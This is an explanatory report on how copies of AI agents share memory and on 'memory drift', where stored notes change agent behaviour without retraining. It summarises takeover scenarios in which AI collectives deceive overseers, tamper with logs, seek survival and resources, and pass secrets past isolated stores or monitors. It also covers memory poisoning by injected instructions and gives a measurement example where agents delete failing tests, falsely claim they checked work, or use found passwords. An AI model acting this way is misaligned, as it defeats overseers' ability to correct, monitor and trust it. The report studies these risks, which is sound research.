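# Shared memory among copies of an AI agent and value drift without retraining

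## Weights, context and the memory that copies share

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks such as fixing software or answering customers. It does this by reading and writing text and running commands. A company can run thousands of copies of one agent at once and give them shared memory, a store that many copies read and write and that outlasts any single task. The store may be a folder of notes, a set of saved procedures, a message board or the codebase the copies work on. By 2026 GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI all offered agents with some form of shared memory.

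Shared memory saves work because each copy can use what the others find out. It also lets an agent change after its developer has finished training and testing it. Some AI safety researchers worry about memory drift, in which the contents of the shared memory cause a lasting change in how the copies tend to act while the model itself stays the same.

### Fixed weights, changing context

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces for a given input. The developer then loads the same weights onto many machines. During ordinary use, the weights stay the same and only the input changes.

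Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model continues that text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. If the continuation calls for a tool, such as a command that lists files, the program runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message for the user. Codex sends the whole history with every query, so the prompt keeps growing. Its length is limited by the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for one query.

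A copy's context is everything it can read while it works on a task, including what it looks up on the way. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, write an agent's behaviour as

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, M_t),$$

the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ at step $t$, given what it observes ($o_t$) and what its memory holds ($M_t$). The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights. Some research systems in their survey go on to train $\theta$, so that the agent gets better at choosing what to store. Writing a note in a commercial memory store changes only $M$, and that is enough to change what the agent does.

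Copies of one model have the same weights $\theta$, so they can differ only because of their context and the randomness in choosing each token. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that in an early run of an experiment where agents had to build a game, 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". People would be very unlikely to overlap this much, and the result suggests that a note that sways one copy will sway most others in the same direction if they read it in the same situation.

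A copy without memory can't use what it learned in earlier tasks. *Build agents that remember your users* (Bhat, 2026) gives the example of a shopping assistant that has to ask a returning customer for her size and budget again. The waste is larger in software. Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of a coding agent on one big codebase. The build, which turns source code into a working program, sometimes fails with an error about a missing file. A script must generate that file first, but the error message doesn't mention the script, so a copy needs twenty minutes to work this out. If every copy runs into the error once, together they spend more than 3,300 hours solving the same problem.

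### How one note reaches ten thousand copies

A memory system turns this into a loop. First a copy does its task, hits the error, finds the script and writes a note. GitHub (2026) gives its Copilot agents a tool for writing notes, which they can call without being asked when they find something likely to matter for future tasks. Each note has a subject, a fact, a reason and citations to the lines of code that support the fact. For the build error, the fact might be "run the generator script before building", with a citation to the line in the build file that expects the generated file. When the fix takes many steps, the copy can instead store a skill, which is a procedure for later copies to follow. Lam and colleagues describe research systems that compress the record of a successful run into reusable rules of this kind.

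The system then has to keep the note, merge it with others or delete it. Forty copies may hit the error on the same morning and write forty versions, three of which name a script that no longer exists. GitHub considered a separate service to tidy up such notes but decided against it because of the cost and complexity. Instead, its agents check a note just before using it, and GitHub deletes notes that go unused for 28 days. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process, called a dream, that tidies the store between tasks. A model reads the existing store and the transcripts of up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store in which it has merged duplicates, replaced stale entries and added "new insights". The old store stays intact, so the customer can compare the two. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a customer can also let the process update memory automatically,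 in which case a model decides what later copies will read and no person has to review the changes.

Forgetting can also be gradual. Lam and colleagues take up a formula from earlier work that gives each note a relevance

$$w(\Delta\tau) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right),$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since a copy last retrieved the note successfully, $\eta$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape of the decline. With $\eta$ at four weeks and $\kappa$ at 3, a note still has a relevance of 0.88 after two idle weeks and practically none after eight. The system drops a note once its relevance falls below a chosen threshold.

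In the last step, a later copy retrieves the note and acts on it. GitHub places the most recent notes about a codebase in the prompt at the start of each session, with instructions to look up the cited lines, store a corrected version if the code contradicts the note, and store the note again if it holds up, which renews its date. Our copy reads the note, checks the build file and runs the script, losing half a minute. It also stores the note again, which extends the note's life. Under both GitHub's rule and the formula, whether a note stays in the store depends on whether copies keep using it.

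To test whether agents would trust false notes in the shared store, GitHub planted some that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that its agents caught and corrected them in every test case. That is reassuring about notes like the one on the build error, which an agent can check against a file. It is much less informative about a note that recommends a way of behaving, because no line of code can contradict it. GitHub's design reflects this difference, since the agent has only its "best judgment" to decide whether users' stored preferences still apply. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that if an outsider smuggles instructions into something the agent reads, the agent may write them into the store, and later sessions will read them as trusted memory.

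### How far a store reaches

The smallest store lasts for one task. When a conversation gets too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Agents working on the same job may also share files. The build note helps for the rest of the task and is then lost unless something else preserves it.

A store can also serve a single user. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex can turn a user's past sessions into files on that user's own machine, though the feature was off by default at launch. Copies working for one programmer would then have a record of the script, but her colleague's copies would still have to find it.

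When a team or project shares a memory, notes from one person's sessions can reach other people. GitHub's Copilot Memory stores facts about a codebase, such as build commands, and shares them with every user of the feature who has access to that codebase. The code review agent and the command-line assistant also receive the coding agent's notes. GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual subscribers in March 2026 (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*), while companies decide for their own staff. In the system described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the customer decides who shares notes, and can create one store for each user, team or project and attach up to eight to a session. Sessions can write to a store unless the customer makes it read-only, and each store holds up to 10,000 notes.

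A few products share memory across a whole company. Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that works in a company's chat channels, shares what it notes in public channels with the entire workspace. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* gives the example of someone in the analytics channel asking about a decision from the data engineering channel. Private channels keep their own store. Anyone in a channel can change its memory by telling the assistant to, which is convenient but lets many people edit what the copies will read. OpenAI has a similar aim for Frontier, its platform for business agents. OpenAI (2026) describes a layer of business context shared by all of a company's agents, which "build memories" from past interactions, and TechInformed's *OpenAI launches Frontier to manage enterprise AI agents* quotes the product page on "durable institutional memory".

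None of these stores pools notes from all of a developer's customers. GitHub limits each fact to the codebase it came from, and Anthropic ties each store to one workspace. A popular open-source codebase comes closest, because its users may work for hundreds of different employers.

### What a store is made of

Text notes and skill files are the simplest forms of shared memory, and people can read both. A codebase or a chat channel can also serve as memory, even if nobody set it up for that purpose. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* counts these as implicit long-term memory. In the running example, a copy might change the build file so that the script runs automatically, instead of leaving a note. Every later copy then benefits from the discovery without reading about it. This kind of memory is hard to switch off, because a company that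 deletes all its agents' notes will still want to keep its code.

Vector memory would be the hardest to inspect. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each step, and a system could save some of these and feed them back to later copies. The lists might hold much more information than a sentence, and people cannot read them directly. The scenario *AI 2027* describes fictional agents with this kind of memory.

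This differs from a vector database, which many ordinary memory systems use as an index. Such a system converts each note into a list of numbers so that it can find notes similar to the present question, then gives the copy the note itself, in words. A person can therefore read what the copies have read.

### Online training

A developer could also put the fix into the weights through online training, which repeatedly updates the model on data from its own recent use, every few days in Redwood Research's example. In many of last week's transcripts, the build failed until somebody ran the script. Training on them changes the weights slightly, and the next version runs the script first without a note in its context.

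A note in shared memory and online training may change an agent's behavior in ways that look the same from outside, but the note is easier to remove. A company can find it, see which session wrote it, and delete it or start a copy without the store. After online training, the lesson is somewhere among billions of weights, mixed with everything else from that week, so there is no single entry to delete. Every copy that runs on the new weights has the lesson. The developer can go back to the old weights, but loses the rest of the update.

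The copies also have less control over what training passes on. A copy that writes a note chooses the words that its successors will read. Redwood Research points out that if the developer instead trains on human ratings of the model's work, people decide which behaviour to strengthen, and a copy has no intended channel for passing on a particular piece of knowledge. Training directly on transcripts or documents is closer to memory, because the next version then learns what the copies wrote.

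### What the products of 2026 deliver

The best public measurement of the benefits comes from GitHub, which gave memory to some users' agents and withheld it from others'. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory, against 83% without. The effect on code review was small, with 77% positive feedback against 75%. Other reported gains are much larger but much less reliable. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* repeats a claim by the retailer Rakuten that memory cut its agents' first-pass errors by 97%, without explaining how Rakuten counted them. Even the modest gain GitHub measured explains why developers want copies to share notes.

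Agents can also share skills, though people still do much of the writing. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an agent that a team builds once, adds skills to and then uses together. The agent remembers corrections and improves with use. Harvey, a legal software company and Anthropic customer, comes closer to having agents write skills for one another. It reports that dreaming lets its agents retain workarounds for particular file types and patterns for particular tools, and that completion rates in its tests rose about sixfold.

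OpenAI advises teams to keep required guidance in a checked-in instruction file or in documentation rather than rely on these stores, and Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* gives similar advice. If ten thousand copies must run the generator script, that instruction should be in a file that people review.

No deployed frontier system is publicly known to use vector memory as a store that copies share. The documented products store text. Some of OpenAI's features use content that customers can't read, but that content isn't necessarily vectors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since June 2026 developers can no longer read the instructions that a main Codex agent gives its helpers, but the encrypted instructions may be ordinary prose.

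Two other features come closer to storing the model's internal activity. OpenAI's servers save some of the model's internal results from earlier queries and reuse them to cut costs. They can do this only when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text, so the saved results add no information beyond that text. The shortened version that replaces a long Codex conversation is harder to judge. Bolin writes that it contains an encrypted item that "preserves the model's latent understanding" of the original, and Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, describes the item as a compressed representation that the user's software never inspects. The item could be saved internal activity or a summary in plain English, and OpenAI has not specified which. Either way, it is used in only one conversation, and the other 9,999 copies never receive it.

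## How takeover scenarios depict copies that pool what they learn

Some AI safety researchers write takeover scenarios, which are step-by-step stories of how AI systems might end up in control against people's wishes. These stories are weak evidence about the future, but they are relevant to memory drift because their writers have to decide what the copies of an AI share and explain how the copies came to pursue the wrong things.

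*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds a series of agents and uses each one to speed up research on the next. A document called the Spec sets out the goals and rules OpenBrain wants the agents to follow. By September 2027, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 do most of the company's research, and their aims differ from those in the Spec. The story has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people keep control.

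### From daily training to shared vectors

In the online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the pooling starts with online training. OpenBrain builds Agent-2, its January 2027 model, so that it never really finishes training. Every day the company updates the model's weights using data that the previous day's version generated, so something one copy works out can be in every copy's weights the next day. By March, OpenBrain uses three data centres full of copies to produce this data and two more to update the weights.

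Agent-3 follows in March with vector memory. The authors expect this because of a bottleneck in how ordinary language models reason. A model that thinks step by step has to write its thoughts down as tokens, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most

$$\log_2(100{,}000) \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

of information. Inside the model, each step works with a list of several thousand numbers. Four thousand numbers at 16 bits each would have room for 64,000 bits, though a model would hardly fill it. Agent-3 feeds such lists back into itself, a way of thinking that the authors call "neuralese", and they estimate that this could pass on over 1,000 times more information than text. It also saves the lists as long-term memory. A copy that had solved the build error from the previous section would not need to write "run the generator script first". It could store something closer to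 its whole grasp of the build system, and a later copy could start from there.

Some of Agent-3's memory banks last for one task. Others serve all the agents that a person or company uses, or all the agents in one type of job, such as programming. A bank for a whole job type would share memories more widely than the products of 2026, since it would presumably carry what programming agents learn at one employer to those at another. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, describes a single big database that copies read and write in vectors, which lets millions of them exchange complex thoughts while working on different projects.

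In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. In June, it runs 250,000 copies on 6% of its computing power. When the company's human researchers suggest an experiment, the agents often reply at once with a report that they tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, so the group does about a year of work every week. By then, when staff say "Agent-4 thinks that," they mean the whole collective.

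In the story, OpenBrain keeps retraining these models while they share memory, so a lesson can reach the other copies through the weights, the memory banks or both.

### Why Agent-4 goes wrong

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that researchers have no agreed theory of what goals such systems would have. In an appendix called "Alignment over time", they adopt one hypothesis to make their story concrete.

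At first the model only predicts text. It can imitate any author and has no settled character. OpenBrain successfully trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Problems begin when OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to complete long tasks on its own. Strict honesty sometimes lowers the model's score, so training gradually loosens what it counts as honest, or teaches it that lying is acceptable when the task requires it. Training changes the model's other aims in a similar way. Collecting information and resources helps with many tasks, as does flattering people, and early on the model does these things to be a better assistant. But working through that reason each time uses computing power, so training gradually removes that step, and the model comes to collect resources for its own sake.

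This leaves Agent-3 dishonest about whatever OpenBrain can't check, but it isn't plotting against the company. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training, mostly in large groups of copies that work together on long projects. OpenBrain also grades the copies for honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the graders can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives to do AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown, and it is willing to deceive OpenBrain to satisfy them.

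The scenario hardly treats memory as a cause of misalignment. Agent-3 and Agent-4 both have vector memory, and the appendix attributes the difference between them to extra training and better training methods. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain builds Safer-1 without vector memory, but it is still misaligned because its training environment is largely the same as before. Safer-2 has a similar design but a new training method, and it has the intended aims. So in the scenario, aims change with training but not with the removal of vector memory. The story stipulates these outcomes without experimental evidence. Safer-1 could also still keep notes in plain text, the kind of memory that companies sell today, so even within the story its misalignment is little evidence about the effects of that kind of memory.

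In AI 2027, vector memory makes the agents more capable and much harder to oversee. OpenBrain's researchers used to learn a good deal by reading a model's written reasoning. With Agent-3, they have to ask the model to translate its thoughts or try to interpret the vectors with weak tools. By September, Agent-3 is monitoring Agent-4 but can't read its vectors either. Bad aims from training can therefore go unnoticed for longer. Safer-1 reasons in English, and the scenario describes it as trapped because people would soon notice any substantial plotting.

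The appendix doesn't follow up a possible link between memory and training. According to Kokotajlo, Agent-3's training data include records of earlier versions doing AI research. If a habit had spread through the copies' memory in the spring, those records would contain it, and training on them could put it in the weights by the summer. An investigator who looked only at the final model would then blame training for a habit that began in the copies' memory.

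### What the collective pursues

The story's account of the copies as a group is closer to memory drift. Single copies of Agent-4 have no drive to preserve themselves. Copies start and stop constantly during ordinary research, and one that resisted being stopped would get in the way. But the collective, and medium-sized groups within it, try to survive and to gain influence and resources. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain this by analogy with human companies, bureaucracies and charities. Survival and resources help an organisation pursue its other goals, and organisations that neglect them tend to lose out to those that don't.

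The analogy has some merit. A government department can fight its own abolition for years even if most of its staff could easily find other jobs. Its procedures and plans outlast the people who wrote them and guide their successors. Copies with identical weights would naturally keep such procedures and plans in shared memory. A new copy that read that its group needed to secure more chips by Friday would start trying to get them, even if nothing in its weights favoured the group's survival. This would be memory drift if such records kept accumulating and lastingly changed how copies acted.

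AI 2027 doesn't specify where the group's drive is located, and training could explain it just as well as shared memory. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research challenges in which a copy has to work with a thousand others, and the score is higher when their joint results are more impressive. Agent-4 trains in even larger groups. This training could easily put both loyalty to the group and indifference to the copy's own shutdown into every copy's weights.

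The appeal to competition is the weaker part of the explanation. Competition shapes human organisations because the losers shrink or disappear. For it to shape Agent-4's collective in the same way, some groups within the collective would have to win computing power from others, and the losers' ways of working would have to disappear. The story doesn't depict this, and the footnote that draws the comparison describes the collective as far more uniform and much less factional than any human organisation. A simpler explanation is that each copy can plan and sees that its project will need resources, but then the collective's drive is mostly the sum of what the copies already do.

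Another footnote in the appendix mentions a process much like memory drift. In the main text, Agent-4's goals gradually change as training continues. The footnote adds "memetic evolution" as another cause, in which ideas spread through the collective, mutate and evolve. At one year per week, the copies accumulate almost nine years of shared history in two months, which the footnote rounds up to a decade. The discussion is two sentences long and gives no example of an idea that spreads or a goal that changes as a result. Redwood Research makes a much fuller argument about such spread.

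The race ending has an even larger shared store. OpenBrain deploys 400,000 copies of Agent-5, linked by a global memory bank, and the authors compare them to a hive mind. A footnote works out that at 200 times human speed, half a year amounts to

$$200 \times 0.5 = 100$$

years inside the collective, enough time for institutions to rise and fall and for new ideologies to form and spread. None of this affects what Agent-5 is for. Agent-4 designed it around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4, and in 2035 the Earth is covered in laboratories and data centres that suit Agent-4's old drives.

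These two claims are hard to believe together, because a century of changing ideologies among copies that share a memory would probably change their common purpose too. One possible reply is that Agent-4 understood its own workings well enough to build a goal that lasts. That is a reasonable assumption about a superintelligence, but it means the ideologies in the footnote can only concern lesser matters, so the example doesn't support the idea that a shared memory changes basic aims.

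Kokotajlo sorts the goals an AI might have into six groups. An AI might follow its written specification, its developers' intentions, or a distorted version of either. It might seek the rewards it received in training, or things that went along with reward, such as knowledge and power. The sixth group covers all other goals, including ideologies, which people adopt and which AIs might also adopt as they reflect. Shared memory has no group of its own, but a shared record of such reflections could spread an ideology to copies that had never thought about the matter.

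Kokotajlo also considers an AI that combines two goals and pursues one of them only when some condition holds. Such an AI might follow the Spec only while it believes people are watching. A false note in shared memory that monitoring has ended could then change the behavior of every copy that reads it. The note would trigger a disposition left by training, without changing the weights or the rule they contain.

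### Locking the memory bank

In *AI 2027*, an agent's memory is a separate module that OpenBrain can suspend or erase, and the company uses this to test Agent-3. An overseer asks a copy to evaluate a plan described as OpenBrain's, then erases the copy's memory and asks it to evaluate the same plan described as a competitor's. If the evaluation changes, the overseer has caught a bias. The safety team can also tempt a copy to misbehave, for instance by pretending that the employee who monitors it has gone on sick leave. If the team doesn't like what the copy does, it can adjust the copy, erase its memory and put it in the same situation the next day.

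In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a committee of company and government representatives votes to slow down, and OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank. Half a million copies of Agent-4 lose their "telepathic" communication and have to write to each other in English on Slack, a workplace chat program, where weaker models read their messages. Researchers then take versions of Agent-4 saved one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its research. They all tell the same basic lie, that the methods are too complicated for people to understand, but contradict each other when the researchers press for details.

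The interrogation distinguishes between what the copies get from their weights and what they get from shared memory. The copies can tell the same lie without contact because they are nearly the same model in the same situation, but they would need a common record to keep a detailed story consistent. Locking the memory bank therefore ends the coordination but, in the scenario, leaves the aims in place. If the aims had come from the memory bank, fresh copies without access to it should have started to cooperate with the interrogators.

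The race ending suggests that separating memory stores may be less effective than it sounds. The government keeps small groups of Agent-5 copies on extra-secure machines for classified work, but Agent-5 has built in loopholes that let those copies pass crucial secrets to the rest of the collective unnoticed.

### How far the authors stand behind the story

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, co-author Eli Lifland says that the team tried to choose the most likely option on the big questions, then filled in many details that were each unlikely. Whether the agents become misaligned was a big question, but their specific goals were a detail, to which he recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The written scenario has similar caveats. For example, its authors find it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about people to some extent, although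 the Agent-4 in the story doesn't.

The AI Futures Project is also unsure about vector memory. In 2025 it knew of no leading company whose best models used such memory. It guessed that the gain was too small to justify less efficient training, because a model that must wait for its own vectors can't learn from many tokens of a text at the same time. It expected this tradeoff to look much better by April 2027. About half a year before that date, the documented products still share text. The project names substitutes that would work similarly in the story, such as an artificial language that people can't follow, or English that looks harmless to monitors but carries hidden messages. It also says that the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly honest English. In that case people would notice misalignment far more easily, and the project says its story would be more optimistic.

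The forecast dates have also moved. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AI of this kind, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best human programmers was 2030. In July 2025 the group revised its forecasting model, which pushed the median back by a year and a half. In early 2026 its median was still later than 2027, though it counted that year among the leading possibilities. By August it had also published a newer project, *AI 2040*. A delay of a few years wouldn't change the argument about memory much, but it would give companies more time to build large shared stores of text first, a step the story largely skips.

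### Rival companies, Sable and the automated firm

In a sequel from early 2026, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. OpenBrain and one rival, NeuroMorph, adopt vector reasoning. The other, Elaris Labs, tries it and finds that it makes a model's cheating on tasks harder to catch, so it keeps its model's reasoning in readable text. By April 2027, the Elaris model is mostly aligned, unlike the other two companies' models.

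The sequel attributes an AI's bad aims to faulty training rather than unreadable memory. Developers who get honest, readable reports from a model notice when training goes wrong and can correct it. When a NeuroMorph model removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die, the cause is training that rewarded speed. In the summer, Elaris finds text too slow and switches to vectors after all, with the help of new tools for examining a model's internal activity. The resulting model, Elara-3, stays on the side of its developers, so vector reasoning can't be what makes the other models turn out badly.

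The sequel also uses memory as evidence. The US government orders OpenBrain and Elaris to hand over the complete memory banks and activity logs of their best models, and isolated copies of each model search the other's records for signs of deception. Agent-4 has already tampered with its logs, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. Memory that copies can edit is unreliable evidence against them unless someone keeps an unaltered version.

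Kokotajlo relies on a related assumption in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and produces a podcast. If one to five companies each run one to three top models in a million copies, he counts about ten minds whose values direct almost everything. This makes sense if a model's values are in its weights. But if notes could change what copies pursue, and each customer's copies had a separate store of notes, one model could split into thousands of groups with different aims. Knowing the ten models would no longer be enough to predict what their copies would do.

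Two works from outside the AI Futures Project give memory a similar role. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about Sable, a model with long-term memory that reasons mostly outside human language and performs better the more machines it runs on. Its developer runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to attack famous mathematical problems, and during the run it begins to plan against the company. The book attributes Sable's preferences to training, which it argues gives AIs preferences that nobody chose. The long run gives Sable time to work out what those preferences imply it should do. Its conduct therefore changes without retraining, but the disposition was already there, as in the example of the false note about monitoring.

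Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* describes companies made up of AIs that can copy their best workers and merge what the copies learn. The essay treats this as a commercial advantage and is mainly about how such firms would perform, not about takeover. Patel expects them to evolve faster than human firms, because a successful one could be copied whole. Such selection could favour firms whose shared memory contains aggressive habits, even if no single copy's values changed.

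The table compares the scenarios. The last column is a judgement on each story's own terms.

| Scenario | What the copies share | Stated cause of the change in aims | Could memory alone have produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: Agent-4's goals | Vector memory, with some banks for a person, company or job type | Training that rewards success and the appearance of honesty; a footnote adds the spread of ideas | Not in the main account, since Safer-1 is misaligned without vector memory; the footnote leaves it open |
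| Kokotajlo and colleagues: the collective's drive to survive | The same | Usefulness for other aims, and competition as among human organisations | Possibly, if plans in the store guide each new copy; training in groups would also explain it |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: Agent-5 | A global memory bank for 400,000 copies | Agent-4 designs the goal | No; the goal outlasts a century of internal history |
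| The 2026 sequel with rival companies | Vector memory; Elaris uses readable text until the summer | Training, which developers correct more easily when they can read the reasoning | No; Elara-3 uses vectors and stays aligned |
| Yudkowsky and Soares: Sable | Long-term memory across many machines | Training creates the preferences, and a long run of thinking draws out their consequences | It could bring out the conduct, but the preferences come from training |
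| Patel: automated firms | Whatever the copies learn, merged | None; the essay is about performance | The essay leaves this open |

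## What counts as a change of values when the weights stay fixed

A takeover scenario can state what its agents want, but with a real agent, people see only what the copies do, and that changes all the time for harmless reasons. A copy that has read the note about the generator script acts differently from one that hasn't, but nobody would say its values have changed. A useful definition of memory drift has to exclude such cases.

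The phrase also has other uses. Lam and colleagues apply it to stored knowledge that gradually departs from the truth, and *DriftGuard* (2026) applies it to memories that an attacker plants. These are possible causes of a lasting change in how copies tend to act, not the change itself. Closer to such a change is what Lam and colleagues call "goal drift", in which biases that build up in an agent's memory shift it away from its original instructions.

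### Measuring the drift

Suppose a tester has a fixed set $S$ of situations in which an agent has to choose between things people care about, such as speed and honesty. As before, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, M)$ is the probability that a copy with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$, here in situation $s$ with shared memory $M$. Let $M_0$ be the memory at the start, when the developer finished testing, and $M_t$ today's memory. For one situation, the difference in behaviour is

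$$d_s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi_\theta(a \mid s, M_t) - \pi_\theta(a \mid s, M_0)\right|.$$

The sum covers every action open to the copy. Halving it gives a number between 0, when the copy behaves exactly as before, and 1, when it never does anything it used to do. The drift is the average over all $|S|$ situations:

$$D(M_0, M_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} d_s.$$

Since $\theta$ is the same on both sides, only the memory can account for the difference. Here is a made-up case with three situations.

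| Situation | Action | Starting memory | Today's memory | $d_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test fails an hour before a release | Fix the code | 0.90 | 0.70 | |
| | Delete the test | 0.02 | 0.22 | |
| | Ask a person | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| A user asks if the copy checked its work, and it didn't | Admit it | 0.97 | 0.91 | |
| | Claim that it did | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| The copy finds a password for a server outside its task | Leave it alone | 0.99 | 0.95 | |
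| | Use it | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The drift is $(0.20 + 0.06 + 0.04)/3 = 0.10$, so today's memory moves a tenth of the probability to other actions on average. The drift would also be 0.10 if the copy had become more careful by the same amounts, because the average doesn't measure direction. It also gives every situation equal weight, though a company may worry more about the password than about the deleted tests.

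The tester has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs, and chance alone produces some apparent drift. If a copy picks each of two actions half the time, fifty runs under each memory will show a difference of about 0.08 on average, even when the true probabilities are the same. The tester therefore needs a comparison in which the memory holds only irrelevant notes. Because a change counts as drift only if it lasts, the tester should also repeat the measurement with new copies on later days.

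*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) uses a similar definition. It compares $p(a \mid x, \varnothing)$, a model's choice of action $a$ on question $x$ with an empty context, with $p(a \mid x, c)$, its choice after accumulating text $c$. It also records the model's stated beliefs. After debates with another model, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position at a rate of 24.9% and its behaviour at 40.0%. A tester who only asked the copies about their values could therefore miss much of the drift.

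### What a note can change

Different notes can lead a copy to the same action. Imagine four that each lead copies to merge a change without running the tests:

- a belief: "These tests check a feature we no longer sell."
- an instruction: "The team lead wants small changes merged without tests."
- a skill: a saved merging procedure that leaves the tests out.
- a priority: "Shipping quickly matters more than catching every bug."

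A tester can tell whether a note changed a belief, an instruction, a skill or a priority by changing one thing at a time. If the copies run the tests again once they learn that the company still sells the feature, the note had changed a belief. If they do so once the team lead withdraws an instruction, they had been following that instruction. If they do so once they get an equally fast procedure that includes the tests, the note had changed a skill. None of these changes restores the old priority, which is how much delay the copies will accept to avoid a bug. They can know all the facts and still accept less delay than before.

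In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure priorities in models' written reasoning. They put a short fact about the user, such as age or a disability, before each of 422 questions about careers, ethics, money and similar matters whose answers shouldn't depend on who asks. Another model labelled every reasoning step by the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or personal experience, and the researchers compared the sequence of labels with the sequence for the same question without the added fact. Facts about the user made a significant difference in all four models (0.77 to 0.90 standard deviations in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.35 to 0.49 in GPT-OSS-120B), but meaningless filler did not. The final answers often remained plausible, so a model's written reasons can change without much effect on what it recommends. Fang and colleagues treat the result as a warning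 sign rather than direct evidence of harm.

### Three tests of a changed value

A new priority is more reasonably called a value if it carries over to unrelated tasks than if it affects only one kind of work. For example, copies that learned to prefer speed while merging code would also check their work less when they draft a contract or process an insurance claim.

Retrieval complicates this test, because a value stored in a note can only affect a copy's behavior when the system supplies the note. In a comment on an essay by Seth Herd, the writer Gwern observed that ChatGPT either had a piece of information from another session or didn't, with nothing in between. A tester should therefore run the unrelated tasks twice, once with normal retrieval and once with the note placed in the prompt by hand. The first run shows how far the drift extends in practice, and the second shows how general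 the disposition is once a copy has read the note.

Another test is whether the change outlives the reason first given for it. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that a person's motive can become independent of its original cause, as when someone who took up running to lose weight keeps running long after losing it. Suppose a note tells copies to skip the tests because of a release on Friday. If the copies still skip the tests the next month, after being told that the release is over, the original reason no longer explains what they do.

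The last test is whether copies protect the change or pass it on, for example by restoring a deleted note or copying it into another store. This is weak evidence by itself, because GitHub instructs its agents to renew any note that proves accurate, so they will pass on the build note too. An agent can also have a value and still let its developer change it, which is what most developers want.

### Private habits in professional work

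*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on the carry-over test by examining whether a user's private habits affect an agent's professional work. In one of its 105 scenarios, the memory records that the user skims novels. The agent has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system, using a tool that can check the data in "quick" or "comprehensive" mode. Skimming novels is no reason to check a catalogue less carefully, so a switch to quick mode counts as a degraded setting.

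The researchers ran each scenario with no memory, with neutral memories and with memories that showed one trait, such as impatience or thrift. They calculated a degradation rate

$$r_c = \frac{|D_c|}{|P^*|},$$

where $P^*$ is the set of settings that matter for the task and $D_c$ contains those that flip from their no-memory value to a worse one under condition $c$. Across eight models, the rate was 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. Simply having something in memory therefore did little damage.

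Part of the effect came from shared words, since a memory full of "quick" may draw a model towards a setting called "quick". To check this, Dabas and colleagues paired each scenario with memories from another scenario that shared no words with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. They also told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, which lowered its rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above its neutral rate of 0.07.

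Researchers can inspect the internal activity of Llama 3.3, and the trait memories shifted that activity in the same direction as an explicit order to be impatient or thrifty. Shifting the activity back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. Dabas and colleagues conclude that models treat private preferences as general instructions. Common memory software makes this more likely because it often drops the personal context when it stores a preference.

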